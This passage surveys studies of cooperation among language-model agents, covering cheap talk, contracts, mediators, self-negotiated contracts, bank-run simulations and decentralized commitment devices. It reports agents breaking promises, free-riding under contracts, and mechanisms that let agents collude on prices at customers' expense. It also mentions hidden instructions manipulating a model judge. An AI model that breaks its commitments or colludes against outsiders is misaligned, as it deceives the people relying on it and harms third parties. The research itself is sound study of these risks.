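Agents that believed promises could do badly among agents that broke them. A single Llama agent playing with four Claude agents tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, and earned an average of 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62. In the volunteer's dilemma, such gaps in earnings were below 0.40. But in a threshold game, trusting the wrong agents can lower an agent's earnings even when the gap is small, because the whole group loses out if it misses the threshold.

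### Whether the message matters or just its presence

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) examines whether messages make agents more consistent from one round to the next. Four small open models played ten-round, two-player games, with or without exchanging one short sentence before each choice. None of the games was a threshold public goods game. The prompts told agents not to reveal their intended action, so the messages were not promises to act in a particular way.

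Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced these changes in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and significantly increased them in five.

Lorè and colleagues separated the effect of a message's content from that of its presence by replaying individual decisions with the same history but different text just before the choice. The unrelated text consisted of statements such as "The sky is blue." They used the model's probability of choosing each action to calculate how likely it was to switch between rounds. The table shows the reduction in this likelihood, in percentage points, compared with no text, so a negative number means more switching.

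| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Unrelated text made three of the models slightly steadier, but attributing that text to the partner made every model less steady than the unrelated text alone. Only Qwen became clearly steadier with a real message than with unrelated text. The reduction was 13.1 points when the researchers showed Qwen its own message as if the partner had sent it, but only 4.4 when they showed it the partner's message as if Qwen had sent it. Both the content and the apparent sender mattered for Qwen.

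These replays do not explain the whole effect. Granite switched 73.5 percentage points less in full games with messages, but the latest message made almost no difference in its replays. Full games with unrelated text would help show whether the messages' content mattered in the full games.

Much of the improvement also came from agents no longer switching actions after every round. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen agents and 83.2 per cent of Granite agents did this, even in a game where one action was always better. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer could produce this pattern. Switching fell much less in the other two models, by 14.5 percentage points in Gemma and 8.3 in Falcon.

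### Steady play, kept promises and cooperation

The two cheap-talk results are compatible. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* measures whether an agent's action matches its announcement, while the study of stability measures whether the action matches the agent's previous one. An agent that promised to contribute every round and never did would be perfectly stable by the second measure, even though it broke every promise.

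Cooperation did increase in the stability experiment. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in 72 per cent of rounds with messages, compared with 42 per cent without, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74. In snowdrift, a game in which both players benefit if even one cooperates, messages raised the cooperation rate from 62 to 84 per cent over ten rounds. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) found no discernible effect of messages in one-shot snowdrift games. Playing repeatedly may have helped, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

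Steadiness has no fixed relation to welfare in the five-agent threshold game. Play is steady both when the same three agents contribute every round, which gives a welfare of 41, and when nobody ever contributes, which gives 0. If the agents take turns contributing, they share the cost fairly and still reach 41, but the switching measure would count this as instability.

An agent's record of reliable contributions can help other agents decide whether to believe its promises, but they can also use it to judge when they can safely free-ride.

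## Contracts and mediators that bind language-model agents

An agent that uses a contract or a mediator does not have to judge whether the others will keep their promises, because software carries out what they agreed. Researchers have tested these mechanisms on language models since at least 2023, mostly in games without a provision threshold.

### Early tests with contracts

In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 agents use contracts in three games. In each round, a randomly chosen agent could propose a penalty for not cooperating, which the offender would pay to the others. The program collected the penalties, but an agent could still break the contract and pay. The paper cites a 2023 workshop paper by Yocum and colleagues that had already tried contracts with language models.

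One of the games was a linear public goods game in which each agent could invest up to 100. The program increased the total by 20 per cent and divided it equally. The reported totals imply groups of five and a maximum welfare of 100. Average welfare was 60 without contracts and 84 with them, and the agents reached full contribution in eight of the ten runs. In one run, an agent rejected the contract and free-rode, and the others copied it until the group stopped using contracts.

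GPT-4 did not always choose a large enough penalty, and in one printed example it proposed 50. In a group of five, investing 100 returns only 24 to the investor, so an agent that invests nothing saves 76 and is still 26 better off after paying the penalty. The contracts also may not have been voluntary. The paper describes unanimous consent, but the printed prompt requires only a majority, which would bind agents that voted against the contract.

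The gain in the prisoner's dilemma is doubtful. The paper reports that total earnings rose from 20 to 60, but two cooperating players can earn only 40 between them under the payoffs in the printed prompt.

In the third game, four agents picked apples that grew back faster when other apples were nearby. Contracts raised the total harvest by a third, but the agents did worse when Yan and colleagues let them choose more of the terms, such as partners and duration. GPT-4 agents sometimes agreed not to pick nearby apples, then picked them and paid the penalty.

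### Four mechanisms on the same games

*CoopEval* compares contracts and mediators with two non-binding mechanisms. Its six players are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each is prompted to maximize its own points. Nearly every possible combination of players was run three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

The four main games are the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, the traveller's dilemma and a public goods game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who picked the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Each player therefore wants to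 undercut the other, until both pick 2.

The public goods game has three players and no provision threshold. Each player can keep 1 point or contribute it, which gives each player 0.5, including the contributor. Each player ends with 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if all do, but contributing always lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5.

The mechanisms work as follows.

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
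- **Reputation:** Players meet new partners every round and see their partners' recent games. A fuller version also includes the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Each player proposes a mediator, which is a rule that gives one action for each possible number of delegating players. The players vote for the proposals they approve of. Each then chooses whether to delegate its move to the winner or act alone.
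- **Contracts:** Each player proposes a payment for every action, which the other players fund or receive in equal shares. After a similar vote, the winning contract takes effect only if all players sign it.

Mediation and contracts are both voluntary, but a mediator chooses the action of an agent that delegates to it, while a contract only changes what each action earns. In the public goods game, for example, a contract could pay each contributor a bonus of 1. Contributing would then leave a player 0.5 better off whatever the others did. If all three contributed, the bonuses would cancel out and each would have 1.5. A mediator could reach the same result by contributing on the players' behalf only if all three delegate, since nobody could then lose by delegating.

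*CoopEval* proves that each mechanism can support cooperation in equilibrium. The result holds if players in the reputation games see the fuller records and play in both repeated settings is likely enough to continue. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, as in the earlier proofs on conditional commitment.

### Which mechanisms the models could use

The scores below run from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows a stag hunt, which the researchers added as a check and left out of the overall score.

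| Mechanism | Score across the four games | Payoff, public goods | Payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1.02 | 3.67 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| Reputation, partners' own records | 0.32 | 1.09 | 4.96 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | 1.05 | 4.89 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.24 | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.44 | 4.33 |
| Everyone cooperates | 1 | 1.5 | 5 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, with or without reasoning. With contracts, the models achieved 88 per cent of the available gain in the public goods game, compared with 47 per cent with mediation. Part of the difference comes from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was in their interest. The models also found it harder to agree on a mediator in this game than in the others.

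Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts may work well because they state the new incentives openly, whereas a player has to interpret a record of past games. The models handled such records badly in the reputation games, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Tewolde, who led *CoopEval*, also cautions that it tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. For instance, the voting stage may have helped contracts and mediators, while the reputation games gave players no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour.

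The ranking is very different in the stag hunt, where contracts helped least. Of the five games, this one is most like a threshold game in which everyone must contribute, because an agent gains nothing by defecting if the others cooperate. With contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged about 3.5 each, about the same as without a mechanism. *CoopEval* suggests that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. Contracts may also distract a model by requiring it to work out new payoffs when evidence that the others will cooperate would be enough.

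### Mixed groups and selection

Payoffs averaged across models can hide large differences between them. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.85, although Claude's result varied widely between repetitions. Any player can secure at least 1 by refusing to sign and keeping its point, so Claude's average means that it signed some contracts it should have refused or played badly under them. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes overly nice to models that occasionally defect.

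The researchers then simulated users who move to better-performing models. They started with equal shares of all six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those that earned more. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. The score rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts. They did not run this simulation for reputation.

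Selection also reversed some early advantages. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B began as the second-best earner and finished second from last as the other models' shares changed. A model that profits from its partners' mistakes does worse once error-prone partners become rare.

This optimistic result depends on the six candidates, which were all general-purpose models given the same instruction. None was designed to exploit the mechanisms. Cooperation collapsed in the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied, where half of the available strategies were selfish, but those groups had no contracts or mediators. The two studies therefore do not settle whether contracts or mediators would sustain cooperation under similar conditions.

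### Applying these devices to a provision threshold

Neither the contracts nor the mediators in *CoopEval* can specify which agents should contribute. A mediator must play the same action for every agent that delegates to it. In the earlier five-agent game, where three contributions of 3 give everyone 10, such a mediator could therefore achieve a total welfare of at most 35 if all five agents delegated. A mediator that chose three contributors at random would achieve 41.

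Contracts are more useful here because they can divide the cost. Suppose each contributor receives a bonus of 2.4, paid equally by the other four agents. If exactly three contribute, the payoffs are:

- contributor: 10 − 3 + 2.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 8.2
- other agent: 10 − 3 × 0.6 = 8.2

Everyone ends up with the same amount, and total welfare is 41. None of the three contributors would gain by stopping, and a fourth would lose 0.6 by joining.

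The contract does not specify which three agents contribute. If all five randomize, the better symmetric equilibrium has each contributing with probability 0.89, which gives a 0.99 chance of success and an expected welfare of 36.1. Without the contract, the figures are 0.66, 0.78 and 29.3. The tipping point falls from 0.34 to 0.11 because an agent now loses only 0.6 on a wasted contribution.

A larger bonus would be worse for the group. If it exceeds 3, contributing is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, so all five contribute and welfare is 35. *CoopEval* treats a contract as strong if it makes cooperation the best choice in every case, a standard that suits a linear game but not this one. In that paper's public goods game, 94 per cent of the contracts that models proposed met the standard.

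### Contracts the agents negotiate themselves

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let pairs of agents discuss their terms freely. The players cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other's help. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each remaining chip, but nothing if it falls short. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

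In the main version, players could promise to pay for the other's future steps, but nothing enforced these promises. The models broke 32 per cent of them on average, from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Wyse and colleagues compared this version with three types of contract that the players could negotiate before moving.

| Contract | Share of the best joint score | Games in which both reached the goal |
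|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Code that pays for named squares | 89% | 79% |
| Plain language, interpreted by a judge model | 75% | 57% |
| Transfer of points after reaching the goal | 78% | 62% |

Only three of the 1,155 moves that the judge approved under a contract were mistakes, so poor judging does not explain why the plain-language contracts failed. On boards where both players needed help, each required two chips from the other, but the contracts covered an average of only about 1.3 squares per player. The players still had to arrange the rest, and they made fewer additional deals under a plain-language contract than under one written in code. They often gave the existing contract as a reason not to trade. Since a player gets nothing without reaching the goal, a contract that covers only part of the route can be worse than none if it stops the players from arranging the rest.

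Contracts did least to produce mutual gains on asymmetric boards, where one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. No game on these boards left both players better off than if they had not interacted when there was no contract, compared with 6 to 10 per cent of games with one, depending on the type of contract. Code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's.

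A contract could easily have left both players better off. A player that takes the shortest route with its own chips scores 70. If the weaker player needs one chip, the stronger player can provide it and lose 5 points, which lets the weaker player score 75 instead of 0. If the contract then transferred 10 points back, the stronger player would finish with 75 and the weaker with 65. Instead, nearly half of the code contracts on these boards covered an equal number of squares on each side. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have settled for an even split because they found it too hard to negotiate the terms while also planning the new route.

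Point transfers let the stronger player ask for more, but they also allowed very unequal deals. In 39 per cent of point-transfer contracts on asymmetric boards, only one player received anything from the other. GPT-4.1 secured a net 12.9 points for the stronger player when it could see the other player's position and chips, compared with 5.1 when it could not.

The benefit of contracts also depended on the delay between making a promise and keeping it. When players could swap chips immediately, both players gained on 20 per cent of asymmetric boards without a contract, and only point transfers raised this figure, to 26 per cent. An immediate swap requires little trust, so there is less need for a contract.

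### Preventing a bank run

A bank run resembles a threshold game in which depositors contribute by leaving their money in the bank. If enough of them stay, the bank survives, but a depositor who stays while the others leave may lose their whole deposit. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates a bank with 15 depositors, a borrower with eight lenders whose loans fall due at different times, and a crowdfunding project. Each of seven models played all the roles, and every combination of model, setting and mechanism was run five times.

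When the agents had no way to commit, 77 per cent of the banks and 83 per cent of the borrowers failed, although both could have survived if the agents had left their money in place. Each early withdrawal forced the sale of assets at a discount, which gave the remaining agents more reason to withdraw.

In the crowdfunding project, fifteen backers can each pledge one unit over nine rounds, and the project can start once it reaches the provision threshold of 14 units. Only 23 per cent of these projects failed. Backers got their pledges back if the project did not start, and they did not lose what they had put in when one agent hesitated. Backers still had some reason to wait, because money in the pool could not earn a return elsewhere.

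Fu and colleagues tested three forms of voluntary, binding commitment.

| Commitment | Who organizes it | Payment for committing | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid offer | The bank, borrower or founder | Yes, if the bank, borrower or project succeeds | None until the term ends |
| Unpaid agreement | The bank, borrower or founder | None | One round's notice |
| Coalition | The depositors, lenders or backers | None | Advance notice, with no return |

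None of these mechanisms has a participation threshold, so a commitment binds an agent even if no other agent commits. Each commitment makes it safer for the next agent to stay, but the first agents to commit take a greater risk.

All three improved average welfare and success rates in every setting. Coalitions worked best for banks and crowdfunding. For banks, they reduced failures from 77 to 26 per cent and raised welfare from 0.22 to 0.74 on a scale from the worst outcome to the best. For the borrower, welfare was higher with unpaid agreements (0.63) than with coalitions (0.56). Success depended on many agents committing early, before withdrawals gave others a reason to withdraw too.

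Paying for commitments cost the organizer almost everything it gained from them. Across the settings, paid offers raised the other agents' average payoff from 0.40 to 0.69 but left the organizer's unchanged at about 0.35. The organizer earned 0.62 with unpaid agreements and 0.67 with coalitions. Early participation was also about twice as high without payment.

The paid offers allowed no exit, and the organizer decided who received one, so agents may have made fewer commitments because the offers were fewer or less flexible, rather than because payment put them off. The organizer also paid only after success, so a depositor worried that the bank would fail would receive no payment if it did. Tabarrok's refund bonus instead pays people when the contract fails. A bank that has run out of money could not pay such a bonus, so someone else would have to guarantee it.

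### Changing the rewards instead

Someone who trains all the agents in a group can change their rewards without asking them to commit. The Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game (MAC-SPGG) is a method for training groups of language models working on the same task. The models take turns, and each sees the earlier models' work before deciding how much effort to contribute. The reward includes a penalty if their total contribution falls short of a required amount. Its creators prove that, under stated conditions, full contribution is the only equilibrium in which every model's choice remains optimal at each step.

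The linear game from the beginning, in which each of five agents can pay 3 to give everyone 2, shows why taking turns matters. Suppose every agent must pay a penalty of 2 unless all five contribute. If the first four have contributed, the fifth gets 7 by contributing and 6 by refusing, so it contributes. The fourth can foresee this, so it contributes if the first three have, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agent. If anyone refuses, the target can no longer be met, and the agents after it have no reason to contribute.

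If the agents chose simultaneously, universal free-riding would also be stable, because a single contributor would lose 1 and still incur the penalty. Taking turns removes this equilibrium but makes mistakes damaging. If the first agent refuses by accident and the others respond as predicted, all five incur the penalty and welfare is −10 instead of 35.

In reported tests, groups trained with MAC-SPGG did better than single models and other methods of cooperation on reasoning, mathematics, programming and language tasks. These tests measure the quality of the joint work, so they provide little evidence about whether agents would cooperate when their interests conflict. The method suits a developer who controls every model in a group. Agents with different owners would need to agree to the new rewards, and an owner who preferred to free-ride could train its agent differently.

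### Who would enforce the agreement

In all these experiments, the program that runs the game also enforces the agreements. Outside a test, a court or the platform where the agents meet could enforce them. So could a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, where many computers check the result and no single operator can easily change it. In the five-agent game, each agent could deposit 3 in a smart contract, which would pay for the shared good once three agents had deposited, or return the deposits if fewer than three had done so by a deadline.

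Sun and colleagues (2023) argue for these devices in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. They point out that an ordinary mediator may misuse private information or act in its own interest, and that cryptographic devices already coordinate trading programs with large sums at stake. Flashbots, an organization that works on blockchain markets, sponsored *Get It Cooperating*, which Xinyuan Sun also co-wrote.

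Sun and colleagues also describe a risk seen in blockchain markets, where whoever decides the order of transactions can often profit by adding, delaying or rearranging them. If a pledge needed three signatures, an agent that could see the pending ones would hold back its own when three others were already waiting, and someone who controlled the order could demand payment for including the third. Encrypting the signatures until the deadline would reduce this problem, but the agents would then sign without knowing what the others had done.

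A smart contract also controls only the money or data it holds. It can collect a deposit, but it needs an outside report to verify that an agent has cut its emissions or done its share of a job. A language model could act as the judge, as it did for Wyse and colleagues, but no one was trying to deceive their judge. Yan and colleagues warn that hidden instructions in a text can manipulate language models, and suggest limiting contracts to a fixed set of forms that software can check. A limited set would also have helped their agents, which did worse with more choices, but it might exclude a contract that suits an unusual situation.

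### Cooperation at someone else's expense

A mechanism that lets agents trust each other can also help them collude, as *CoopEval* acknowledges. Its traveller's dilemma is an example. The paper explains the game as two sellers who undercut each other's prices. Full cooperation means that both choose the highest price, which in a real market would be price-fixing. On a scale from 2 to 5, average earnings were 2.2 without a mechanism, 4.0 with mediation and 4.1 with contracts. Selection raised the mediation and contract averages to 5.

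The prompts mentioned only numbers, not sellers or customers, and gave no sign that anyone else would lose, so the results do not show that the models would knowingly fix prices. But the devices worked as well as they did in games where cooperation harms nobody, and the scores counted only the players' earnings.

Requiring every player's signature does not protect the people who would pay the higher price, because they are not players. An agreement can work even when it is hidden from them, so the privacy that protects agents from a dishonest mediator also makes collusion harder to detect. A platform could publish its contracts. It could also refuse certain types, such as agreements on prices, but only if it can recognize them.

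Tewolde argues that tests should examine who benefits and who bears the burden, and proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each device, listing its requirements, test results and any safety failures. In a threshold game, these tests would have to cover agents outside the agreement, because some agents could use a perfectly reliable contract to commit to free-riding, as in the earlier five-agent example.
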